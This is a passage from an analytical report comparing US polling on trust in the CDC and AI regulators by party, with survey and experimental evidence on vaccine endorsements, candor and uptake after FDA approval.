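| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 2025 | CDC recommendations to improve health | 77% | 92% | 63% |
| Annenberg, November 2025 | CDC information on vaccine safety | 52% | 56% | 49% |
| KFF, January 2026 | CDC information on vaccines | 47% | 55% | 43% |
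| Ipsos, March 2026 | Federal childhood vaccine recommendations | 60% | 66% | 63% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March 2026 | CDC recommendations to improve health | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| KFF, summer 2026 | CDC information on health | 51% | 58% | 49% |

KFF's January poll and Harvard's March poll found almost the same national figure, but the parties ranked in opposite order.

The two polls from March 2025, taken only weeks apart, show how much a question's wording can matter. Harvard's figure was 15 points higher than Ipsos' overall and 21 points higher among Republicans. Harvard's second-best answer was "somewhat", while Ipsos' was "a fair amount", and people probably find it easier to say they somewhat trust an agency. Harvard also asked about recommendations, and a person might follow the CDC's advice to exercise while doubting what it says about COVID.

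But a more generous question cannot explain why Harvard's figure for Democrats was the highest in the table in 2025 and the lowest in 2026. One possible explanation is that the CDC's recommendations had changed. In January 2026 the agency cut the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination, so a Democrat could trust its data and reject its advice. If that were the main reason, Democrats should also have distrusted federal vaccine recommendations when Ipsos asked about them in March, but 66% still said they trusted them. Some may have had the old recommendations in mind, since only about half of the public had heard much about the changes.

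The definition of a Democrat cannot explain the difference either. Harvard, unlike KFF, counts independents who lean Democratic as Democrats. These leaners make up about a third of the wider group, judging by the group sizes in the Harvard and Annenberg samples. Even if none of them trusted the CDC, adding them to KFF's Democrats would lower the 55% only to about 37%. Timing is also a poor explanation, because Democrats' trust would have had to collapse after January and recover by the summer.

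Earlier questions in Harvard's 2026 interview may have affected people's answers about their current trust in the CDC. Interviewers first asked people how much they had trusted the CDC before Trump took office. They then reminded them that new people had come in to lead the federal health agencies "under President Trump's administration", and asked whether this made them trust the agencies more or less. In response, 85% of Democrats said less and 52% of Republicans said more. The interviewers asked about current trust in the CDC only after this. A Democrat who had just reported losing trust would be under some pressure to give a low answer, and a Republican who had reported gaining it, a high one. These effects would largely cancel out in the national figure, which is where Harvard and KFF agree. If the 2025 interview did not open with these questions, part of the fall from 92% to 34% reflects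 the change in the questionnaire.

The reversal is therefore well supported for views of the people running the CDC. When Harvard and de Beaumont asked about the federal health agencies' actions since early 2025, 80% of Republicans and 14% of Democrats approved. For trust in the CDC as a source of information, the evidence points to convergence, with Democrats' trust falling most of the way to Republicans' already lower level. The parties' trust in the FDA has converged too. In KFF's summer poll, 52% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans trusted it, a difference small enough to be chance.

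Smaller differences between polls may not reflect real differences in trust. Annenberg asked virtually the same question about the CDC and vaccine safety in November 2025 and February 2026, and got 52% from its one-off sample and 59% from its standing panel. Differences in wording can also get lost when others report a poll. CIDRAP's *Trust in federal government drops when it comes to childhood vaccines*, a news story from a research center at the University of Minnesota, reported that 66% of Democrats "trust the agency", meaning the CDC, but the Ipsos question had not mentioned the CDC. A reader who also saw Harvard's figure would have believed that both 66% and 34% of Democrats trusted the CDC in the same month.

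### When doctors and the CDC disagree

For decades the CDC and the main medical associations gave much the same advice. Their advice began to diverge in late 2025, and by early 2026 they were recommending different childhood vaccines. Annenberg's November 2025 survey asked people whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the CDC and the American Medical Association (AMA), a national association of doctors, disagreed about a vaccine's safety. Of those surveyed, 35% chose the AMA, 16% chose the CDC, 21% said neither and 27% were not sure.

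More people preferred the AMA to the CDC in both parties, by 43% to 18% among Democrats and by 31% to 13% among Republicans, even though a Republican administration was in charge of the CDC. Another 32% of Republicans would accept neither recommendation, compared with 8% of Democrats. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people over 65 chose the AMA by 50% to 13%, while adults under 30 were about evenly divided, with 24% for the CDC and 19% for the AMA.

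The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), which represents children's doctors, does better still. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people about a disagreement over whether newborns should get the hepatitis B vaccine; 42% sided with the AAP and 11% with the CDC. In an Ipsos survey, 35% had more confidence in the AAP's guidance on childhood vaccines, 8% had more in the CDC's, and 23% chose the option of equal confidence in both. The Ipsos question described the AAP as an organization of doctors who care for children and the CDC as a federal agency, which may have helped the AAP, though both descriptions are accurate.

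People asked to choose between two sources may still trust the one they don't choose. In the same Annenberg survey in which 11% chose the CDC, 60% were confident that it provided trustworthy information on public health, and 77% were confident that the AAP did. Moderate trust in an agency may be enough for people to accept its claims while nobody contradicts it, but that trust may collapse once a body they trust more disagrees. This would be a problem for an AI regulator if an outside auditor publicly disputed its approval of a system.

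### Science, government or whoever holds office

In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, 87% of Democrats trusted university scientists' health recommendations and 34% trusted the CDC's, so distrust of science does not explain their answers. It explains more about Republicans, whose confidence in scientists fell in 2020 and 2021 and has not recovered under a Republican president. Even so, 69% of Republicans trusted university scientists in the Harvard poll, and 76% told Pew Research Center that government investment in research is worthwhile. At least eight in ten people in each party told KFF that they were confident in the safety of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine for children, while 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident in the safety of COVID vaccines for children. If Republicans rejected science in general, their confidence in the two vaccines should not differ so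 much. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication, suggested to Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from scientific findings rather than to the findings. COVID led to far more unpopular policies than measles has.

There is some evidence that distrust of government explains the fall in confidence in health agencies. People's confidence in their own doctors hardly changed between 2024 (88%) and 2026 (87%), while confidence in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health fell by 11 to 14 points. In December 2025 Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, was asked about falling trust in the agency and cited a study showing a decline in trust in doctors and hospitals. The Annenberg Public Policy Center pointed out that most of that decline had happened during the pandemic, and that trust in doctors had since been fairly flat. Confidence in state and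 local health departments, which Kennedy does not run, fell by 14 and 12 points in Harvard's poll, so doubts about the federal agencies may have spread to them.

People trust some parts of government more than others. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 67% of Americans were confident in career scientists at the federal health agencies and 43% in the agencies' leaders. The question about leaders named Kennedy as their overseer, which probably widened the gap, but respondents still distinguished between an agency's staff and its leaders. They may find that distinction harder to apply to the agencies' guidance. When Ipsos asked in March 2026 whose views federal health guidance mainly reflected, 30% said the Trump administration's, 30% said career scientists' and 38% were not sure.

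Who holds office best explains the recent changes. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who told Pew that the United States was losing ground in science rose from 37% to 65%, while the share of Republicans fell from 44% to 32%. Confidence in scientists stayed about the same in both parties. This explanation also fits the Environmental Protection Agency, which is outside Kennedy's department. In Annenberg's panel, confidence in what the agency says about climate change and health fell from 70% in July 2024 to 53% in February 2026.

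Party loyalty may not fully explain this, because people had other grounds for revising their view of the CDC. Kennedy had replaced the agency's vaccine advisers, and 68% of the public and 54% of Republicans thought federal health recommendations were too influenced by leaders' personal beliefs. But many people did not know the details. Days after the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 20% of people correctly picked the new statement as the one on the site, 19% picked the old one, and half were not sure. Many people were probably judging the CDC by its leaders rather than by what it published.

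Democrats could still agree with particular advice from officials they distrusted. In Harvard's poll, 89% of Democrats supported the new federal advice to limit added sugar and highly processed food, though only 37% supported the overall changes to the dietary guidelines. Some of that difference reflects the guidelines' other recommendations, such as eating more beef and whole milk, which 44% of Democrats supported. But people had also long heard that sugar was bad for them, so they did not need to trust Kennedy to believe it. Most people have no such prior knowledge about the risks of an AI system, so whether they accept a claim that it is safe may depend more on whether they trust the speaker.

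When the CDC's leaders changed, Democrats trusted the agency less, but Republicans mostly did not trust it more, except when Harvard's questions reminded them of Trump. The theory that people trust those who share their values predicted that Republicans' trust would rise as Democrats' fell. An agency that changes leaders can apparently lose one party's trust without regaining the other's. If AI regulators run the same risk, a few changes of government could leave them with little trust from anyone.

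### What repeated surveys cannot show about causes

Several things changed at once in 2025, including the CDC's leaders, advisers and vaccine advice. Polls taken before and after can measure the combined effect of these changes, but not the effect of each one. Annenberg's question about people's own doctors provides a rough comparison, which shows that something specific to the agencies affected trust but not which change was responsible.

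Trust within each party can also change when nobody changes their mind about scientists. James Druckman, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, argues that part of the party split over science arose because groups with lower trust, particularly religious people, moved toward the Republicans over several decades, while graduates moved toward the Democrats. For example, suppose two parties have 100 members each, and 85 members of the first and 90 of the second trust scientists. If five trusting members of the first party switch places with five distrustful members of the second, the figures become 80 and 95. These moves don't change the national level of trust, which fell ten points in Pew's surveys between April 2020 and December 2021. Many people must therefore have changed their minds in that period, though people changing parties may well explain much of the slower divergence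 before it.

Asking people directly what changed their minds is not much more reliable. In KFF's January poll, 80% of Democrats who had heard about the new childhood vaccine schedule said it made them trust the health agencies less. That is about six in ten of all Democrats. Yet the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines had fallen only nine points since September. Some had stopped trusting it earlier, and others presumably trusted it less but still gave a favorable answer. Some may have said they trusted the agencies less simply because they disliked the change. Saying so does not show whether a person would still take the agencies' advice.

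It is still unclear how much of the reversal Harvard found came from reminding respondents who runs the CDC. A pollster could find out at little cost by asking half of a sample about the agency at the start of the interview and the other half after such a reminder, then comparing the gap between the parties in each half.

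## Surveys of whom people trust to judge AI safety

Democrats now trust the government less than Republicans do to regulate AI, a reversal of the parties' earlier positions. Polls disagree about whether trust in the CDC has reversed in the same way. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) gives the percentage of Americans with little or no confidence in the government and in companies, before and after President Trump returned to office.

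| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Rep. | Dem. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The share of Democrats who doubt the government rose by 20 points, while the share of Republicans who do fell by only nine. Most Republicans still lack confidence in an administration of their own party. Democrats' and Republicans' views of companies moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, so the national figure did not change. A poll that reports only national figures would miss these partisan shifts. Fox News found in January 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, about the same as in 2023.

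The swap had happened by March 2025, about ten weeks after the inauguration. In a survey that month, included in Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025), 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Another 38% of Republicans distrusted it, compared with the 61% who lacked confidence in 2026. Some may have become disillusioned during the year, but the earlier question was about "the U.S." and the later one was about its government, which Republicans probably like less than the country.

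A change of government cannot directly explain the shift in views of companies, because the president does not run them. Views of AI itself also shifted. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The survey used an opt-in online panel, but the pattern matches Pew's. Democrats could reasonably expect companies to be less careful under an administration that opposes strict rules. That would not explain why Republicans became more confident, unless they thought the rules were doing harm. The theory that people trust those who seem to share their values explains both changes more simply.

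### Wanting oversight and doubting the overseer

Americans in both parties want more oversight of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 65% said the government had done too little to regulate it. The figure was 68% in the center's next survey, which ended in July, but the rise could be due to chance. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Most respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, with 29% answering "not so much" and 45% saying they had none at all.

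The polling firm Verasight surveyed 1,690 adults in June 2026. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% wanted independent third parties to review the most powerful models, including 91% of Democrats and 87% of Republicans. But when asked whether they trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, which was then in a public dispute with the government over a new model. The other 56% did not choose one over the other. Only 9% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were genuine attempts to protect the public, while 43% thought the companies had designed them mainly to benefit themselves.

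People can doubt a regulator and still want more regulation, because some doubt it for regulating too little. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in American data from 2023 that people who trusted the government more were also more likely to support AI regulation. By 2026 the parties no longer fit that pattern. Democrats had less confidence in the government than Republicans did, but 80% of them thought it had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Democrats did not distrust regulators in general, since 54% told Pew in 2025 that they trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively.

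Someone who thinks a regulator is too lax has reason to doubt its approvals and believe its refusals, while someone who thinks it is hostile to the industry has reason to do the opposite. Pew's question counts both as lacking confidence. If Republicans in 2024 mostly feared too much regulation and Democrats in 2026 mostly feared too little, similar percentages lacking confidence would reflect nearly opposite complaints.

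Verasight's respondents were also more willing to let the government decide than to trust its judgment. In a dispute over AI safety, 49% thought the government should have the final say and 15% thought the companies should. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were about equally likely to choose the government, although Democrats had far less confidence in the government of the day. 81% of respondents supported giving the government the power to block a risky model. These answers suggest that many Democrats accept the government's right to decide while doubting the people who would decide, which is close to what legitimacy requires. They may also just prefer a government they distrust to a company with a commercial interest in the decision.

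### Companies, governments and independent experts

How people rank possible AI overseers depends on what the overseer would do. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a spring 2025 Gallup survey that asked who should test AI systems before release. Independent experts came well ahead of the government, and companies came last. A year later, Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) asked 2,840 registered voters who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, and companies came first. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between government-led and company-led standards.

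| Poll | Question | Independent body | Government | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vigers and Lall, spring 2025 | Who should test systems before release | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Verasight, April 2026 | Who should be primarily responsible for safety | 26% | 28% | 43% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Who should lead on safety standards | — | 62% | 24% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in a dispute | — | 49% | 15% |
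| Verasight, June 2026 | Whom people trust more to judge a model's safety | — | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) |

Gallup's percentages add up to 157, so many people wanted more than one kind of tester. Some of the 72% who chose independent experts presumably wanted them to check the companies' own tests rather than replace them. When Verasight allowed only one answer in April, the independent body came third.

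The companies' 43% looks out of line with every other result in the table. The most likely reason is the word "responsible", which can mean having a duty as well as having power. Most people would say a carmaker is responsible for its brakes but would still want someone else to inspect them. Regular voters seemed warier of leaving safety to the companies, with 37% of people who had voted in a primary election choosing the companies, compared with 46% of those who had not.

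Trust also depends on whether an institution would be using AI or judging its safety. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) scored each institution by subtracting the share of people who distrusted it to use AI responsibly from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14, which was better than the federal government. But Verasight's respondents preferred the government to Anthropic by two to one as a judge of safety. A company could therefore have satisfied customers and still persuade few of them that its product is safe.

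Support is more divided when pollsters offer a longer list of possible overseers. In *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 28% of registered voters wanted the tech industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Among daily AI users surveyed by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that studies corporate behavior, the most popular safety monitor was a federal agency similar to the FDA, chosen by just 23%. Any overseer would therefore be the first choice of only a minority, though people may tolerate their second choice.

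### RAND's question about who should run AI

The research organization RAND made the most direct attempt to learn which kinds of institution Americans would trust with advanced AI. For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025. When asked how important it was for a responsible entity to monitor the most capable systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10, and 48% gave a 10. The researchers then asked whom people "would trust most to manage and operate" such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and none of the above.

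"None of the above" was the most common answer. The list had no separate option for people who were unsure, so this answer includes both people who were undecided and anyone who had considered every institution and trusted none of them. Sargent and colleagues treat it as a way of declining to answer and conclude that many people have not yet formed a view, which may be right for some respondents. An AI regulator might win over undecided people by doing good work, but people who trust none of the listed institutions might need a different kind of institution.

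Among people who picked an arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships. People who cared more about monitoring also had a stronger preference for multinational control. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, after adjusting for age, sex, income and views on competition with China. The odds rose by about 12% for the US government and fell by about 9% for private firms.

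These results are limited evidence about safety assurances because the question asked who should "manage and operate" AI systems, and people may want a different arrangement for checking them. Someone who wanted private firms to operate AI and a government agency to inspect them would have had to choose one. A partnership may have appealed because it seemed to include both. The analysis also did not include party affiliation, so it cannot show whether Democrats and Republicans rejected the same institutions.

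### Trust in AI regulators outside the United States

Americans are less likely than people in many other countries to trust their own country to regulate AI. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. The figures ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, and 37% trusted the United States. Many of the most advanced models are American, so people abroad may have to rely on assurances from a country that most of them do not trust to regulate AI.

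People outside the United States also want more oversight. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. They found that 70% thought AI needed regulation, while 43% thought existing laws were adequate. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 72% of people would feel more comfortable with AI if it were governed by laws and regulation, up from 62% about two years earlier. They also found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

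These surveys show demand for regulators with real powers, but they cannot show whether trust in those regulators would last through a change of government. Detecting a partisan reversal in trust would require asking the same questions before and after such a change. The reversal may be weaker in countries where new governments less readily replace agency leaders.

### Whether AI is a partisan issue

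Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said of its spring survey that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". Majorities in both parties said the government had done too little, but the Democratic majority was 24 points larger. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) has stronger evidence of agreement, from questions that mentioned no politician. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

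The result was very different when a question named politicians. In the same spring survey, Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, and 73% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap is very large, though it was the smallest among the eight issues in the survey. More than a fifth of each party thought the two would have done about the same.

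Republicans and Democrats are also diverging in their views of the companies. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the reputations of the 100 most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Still, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans (The Washington Times, 2026).

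Anthropic is the exception, with a gap of one point and a rank of 15th, compared with 68th for OpenAI. The administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products earlier in the year, which might have lowered its support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats. These ratings can't be used to check this, because Anthropic was new to the list in 2026. When Verasight asked in June whether people trusted the company or the government more, 38% of Republicans chose the government and 9% chose Anthropic.

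The claim that AI is not yet partisan is fairly accurate for rules but much less so for the people and companies involved. The people and companies matter more for safety assurances, because trust in an assurance depends partly on who gives it. Neither party has won firm public trust on AI so far. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes a September poll in which about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. If the parties take clearer sides, the agreement on rules could shrink too.

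### When the independent reviewer has a name

The 89% support for independent review is for an unspecified reviewer. A Republican may picture engineers with no ties to the federal government, while a Democrat may picture academics who take no money from the industry. Both can endorse "independent, third-party evaluators" without agreeing on a single real organization. Supporting a review requirement also doesn't commit them to believing the result.

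Support is lower when a pollster names the tester and quotes its critics. The AI Policy Institute described a program in which "government experts" test models before release, then gave one argument for it and one against. It found 59% in favor and 23% opposed, whereas at most 11% of Verasight's respondents can have opposed independent review. The tester's identity cannot explain the whole difference, because the two polls used different samples and the institute let people answer "not sure". The institute also quoted both sides on a bill that would make companies run safety tests before release, and 71% supported it, 12 points more than supported testing by government experts. The government's role may therefore reduce support somewhat. But the gap could also arise because the bill was compulsory and the testing program was not, since 65% of the same respondents preferred required review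 to voluntary review.

Republicans were more favorable than Democrats to testing by government experts, by 65% to 56%. One would expect this with a Republican in the White House, but the nine-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points.

In a small survey experiment, Verasight asked about a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It told a random half of respondents that the idea came from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, but the proposal was otherwise identical in both versions. Support among Republicans was 59% without his name and 48% with it. If about a third of the sample was Republican, this 11-point drop is only slightly larger than chance would easily produce. The result may also be a weak guide to how people respond to safety reviewers, because Sanders was the author of a controversial plan, whereas a reviewer would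 at least try to look neutral.

Support for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, is an apparent counterexample, but it doesn't show that people would believe the office's findings about a particular model. The AI Policy Institute named CAISI, explained its work, quoted both sides and asked whether Congress should make it permanent by law. Support was 64% overall, 67% among Democrats and 66% among Republicans. Most respondents had probably never heard of CAISI and were reacting to the description. Respondents were also told that a future administration could eliminate or weaken the office, which gives each party a reason to want it protected from the other.

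A familiar name can also help an organization win trust. More people in both parties would follow the American Medical Association than the CDC if the two disagreed about a vaccine's safety, but doctors earned that trust over decades of treating patients. AI evaluators have no comparable relationship with the public. They would also make enemies, because blocking a model could cost its developer billions of dollars, and approving one would anger people who think it dangerous. Either side could then seek support from a political party. Respondents were not asked about any private evaluator by name, such as METR, or whether they would believe its verdict after a president had attacked it.

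## Experiments and vaccination records on official health assurances

Research on COVID vaccines comes closer than polls about trust to showing how people will respond when a person or agency declares a product safe. Experiments randomly varied who endorsed a vaccine and what participants read about it, and governments recorded how many people got vaccinated. The two kinds of evidence sometimes conflict. In experiments, Americans were more willing to take a vaccine with full FDA approval than one with an emergency authorization. But when the FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine in August 2021, first doses did not surge.

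### The kind of approval and the endorser

*Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (Kreps, Prasad and colleagues, 2020) reports a conjoint experiment run in July 2020, five months before the first vaccine authorization. It showed 1,971 adults five pairs of imaginary vaccines and asked them to choose one or neither from each pair. The vaccines varied in seven features, of which effectiveness mattered most. People were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine that was 90% effective than one that was 50% effective. Cutting the risk of hospitalization or death from side effects from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million raised the likelihood by seven points, and emergency authorization instead of full approval lowered it by three.

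People were nine percentage points more likely to choose a vaccine if the CDC recommended it than if President Trump did, and six points more likely if the World Health Organization did. Joe Biden's endorsement did two points better than Trump's, a difference that could be due to chance. Every hypothetical vaccine had an endorser, so we can't tell from these figures whether the CDC attracted people or Trump put them off. The figures are also averages across the parties, so the small gap between Biden and Trump may conceal large and opposite reactions.

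No combination of vaccine features persuaded everyone. An estimated 71% of people would be at least slightly likely to take one of the most appealing vaccines, compared with 40% for one of the least appealing.

In a second experiment, Kreps, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) asked 1,096 adults about one imaginary vaccine at a time (*Public attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccination*). Emergency authorization, rather than full FDA approval, lowered willingness to take the vaccine by seven points. The drop was 11 points among people who thought vaccines in general were extremely safe, but small among those who believed the most false claims about COVID treatments. Full approval therefore mattered most to people who already thought well of vaccines. The others may have thought the agency would approve almost anything under either procedure, although people's opinion of vaccines is an imperfect guide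 to their trust in the FDA.

### Endorsements, guidance and facts

Baxter-King and colleagues did include people who saw no endorser in their ten survey experiments, which ran between October 2020 and December 2022 with 85,191 respondents. In the first, about two-thirds of people who saw no endorsement said they would probably take a free vaccine with mild side effects. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by nine percentage points because it put off Democrats, though it attracted strong Republicans. An endorsement from Anthony Fauci, who headed the government's infectious disease institute, raised it by about five points, with no clear difference between the parties. When both men endorsed the vaccine, the two effects roughly canceled out. Much of the CDC's advantage over Trump in the first conjoint experiment may therefore have come from people's dislike of Trump.

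| Message | Who saw it | Willing or in favor without it | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trump endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | About 67% | −9 |
| Fauci endorses a vaccine, October 2020 | All adults | About 67% | +5.5 |
| Biden endorses the vaccine, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | — | −10 |
| Obama endorses the vaccine, spring 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | — | −11 |
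| CDC says only the unvaccinated need masks, June 2021 | All adults | 24% | +6 |
| CDC says everyone needs masks, September 2021 | All adults | 68% | +1.5 |
| Doctor explains how contagious Delta is, September 2021 | Unvaccinated adults | 28% | +2 (could be chance) |
| Facts about a winter surge and boosters, late 2022 | Vaccinated adults without a booster | 56% | +8 |
| The same facts, about a child's booster | Parents of vaccinated children | 60% | +16 |
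| The same facts, about a child's first vaccination | Parents of unvaccinated children | 39% | +6 (could be chance) |

By spring 2021, many of the people who wanted a vaccine had already had one. Among people who were still unvaccinated, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama backfired, even with Democrats. Baxter-King and colleagues, who had not expected this, suggest that the unvaccinated Democrats may have had little loyalty to their party, or that people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

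The researchers also asked who should wear masks indoors and, for a random half of respondents, put the words "Following CDC recommendations" before the answer that matched the agency's current advice. Unlike Trump's name, this label raised support for that answer by the same small amount in both parties, whether the CDC was relaxing or tightening its advice. The label contained no facts about masks, and Republicans already trusted the agency less than Democrats did, so the result counts against the idea that an assurance backed only by the speaker's reputation will always divide the parties. But some respondents may just have taken the label as a hint about the correct answer. The experiments also took place before Democrats' trust in the CDC fell in 2025, so the same label might now divide people much as Trump's name did.

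Facts about the disease and the vaccines either affected members of both parties similarly or affected neither group. However, facts about boosters made vaccinated people clearly more willing to get one, while no set of facts had a clear effect on people deciding about a first vaccination. The fairest comparison is between parents of vaccinated and unvaccinated children, because both groups read the same text. It increased willingness to get a booster for a vaccinated child by 16 points. Willingness to vaccinate an unvaccinated child rose by six points, which could be due to chance.

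These are all changes in what people said they would do or support. Baxter-King and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance. In two of the five experiments on facts, they could not rule out a difference of ten points between the parties. The evidence that people did not respond along party lines is stronger for mask guidance, where any difference was smaller than five points.

### Whether candor builds trust

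*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments on how openly to describe a vaccine's drawbacks, with more than 13,000 American and Danish participants. Some read vague reassurance about a vaccine, while others read specific facts that were either favorable or unfavorable. Unfavorable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs.

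A British experiment found a smaller benefit and no loss of trust. In April 2021 researchers randomly assigned 2,928 adults to read one of three messages, according to The Communication Initiative, a network for people who work in communication and development. One message encouraged vaccination and was adapted from the National Health Service's website. Researchers compared it with wording that set out benefits, risks and uncertainties. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that readers found the balanced wording no less trustworthy, and that people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy.

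The evidence from people who had resisted vaccination for longer is less encouraging. Wegwarth, Hertwig and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant people in Germany in the winter of 2022–23. When asked which of four messages was most trustworthy, 28% chose one that gave absolute numbers for both benefits and harms, and 29% chose one that said only that the vaccine was 90% effective. Yet among those who thought officials and scientists had left something out, 42% named detailed numbers on side effects as the most important omission. By then, people may have been too suspicious to trust a message much more for including the information they had found missing.

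The CDC's new wording on its web page claimed that studies had not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism, which contradicted decades of research, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back CDC inaccurate vaccine claims*. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, Böhm, Schneider and colleagues (2026) showed 2,989 American participants the old wording, the new wording or neither. Those who read the new wording thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to get vaccinated, trusted the CDC less and were more inclined toward conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar across political views, according to CIDRAP's *Words matter*. Because the new wording was inaccurate, the experiment may be weaker evidence against candor than it first seems.

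In both studies the unwelcome message made people less willing to get vaccinated, but it raised trust in one and lowered it in the other. The difference makes sense if people treat what an agency says as evidence of its honesty. Suppose a listener is 50% sure an agency is honest. The listener expects an honest agency to disclose a real side effect 90% of the time, and one that cares only about promoting the vaccine to disclose it 20% of the time. After a disclosure, the listener should be 82% sure the agency is honest. Now suppose the agency instead announces that a settled question is still open. If the listener expects an honest agency to do that 5% of the time, and one with an agenda against vaccines to do it 50% of the time, the listener's confidence should fall from 50% to 9%.

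The second calculation applies only to listeners who know that the question is settled, and many do not. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public's Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) reports that 63% of adults had heard the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Few were firmly convinced either way, and to the rest the new wording might have looked like candor. But the page also stated that "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities", which gave readers another reason to distrust the CDC, itself a health authority. The experiment tested the passage as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of the doubt from that of the accusation.

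The University of Copenhagen, which employs one of the researchers, stressed in *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) that the study is not an argument against openness. The researchers want agencies to express uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. That advice is harder to follow for AI, where experts disagree about how much the evidence has settled. When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low", some readers could see the change as an honest response to real incidents, but they had no large body of research for judging whether it was the right size.

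### First and second doses after full approval

Two months before the FDA fully approved the Pfizer vaccine on August 23, 2021, about three in ten unvaccinated adults told KFF that full approval would make them more likely to get vaccinated. If they meant what they said, first doses should have risen after the approval.

Bailey and Wilson (2022), in *Vaccine Uptake in the US After Full Food and Drug Administration Approval*, estimated how many people would have been vaccinated without the approval. Because this number can't be observed, they used a synthetic control, an artificial series that serves as the comparison. They fitted a statistical model to the 30 days before approval to estimate how daily vaccinations in the United States were changing and how they related to daily vaccinations in the United Kingdom, where the FDA's decision had no force. They then used the model to project US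 vaccinations until just before President Biden announced his vaccination rules in September. The estimated effect of approval is the difference between the actual count and the projection.

| Doses given after approval | Projected | Actual | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doses | 7.4 million | 6.2 million | −16% (−29% to −5%) |
| Doses completing a course | 3.4 million | 6.1 million | +77% (+51% to +104%) |
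| All doses | 9.8 million | 13.2 million | +36% (+17% to +53%) |

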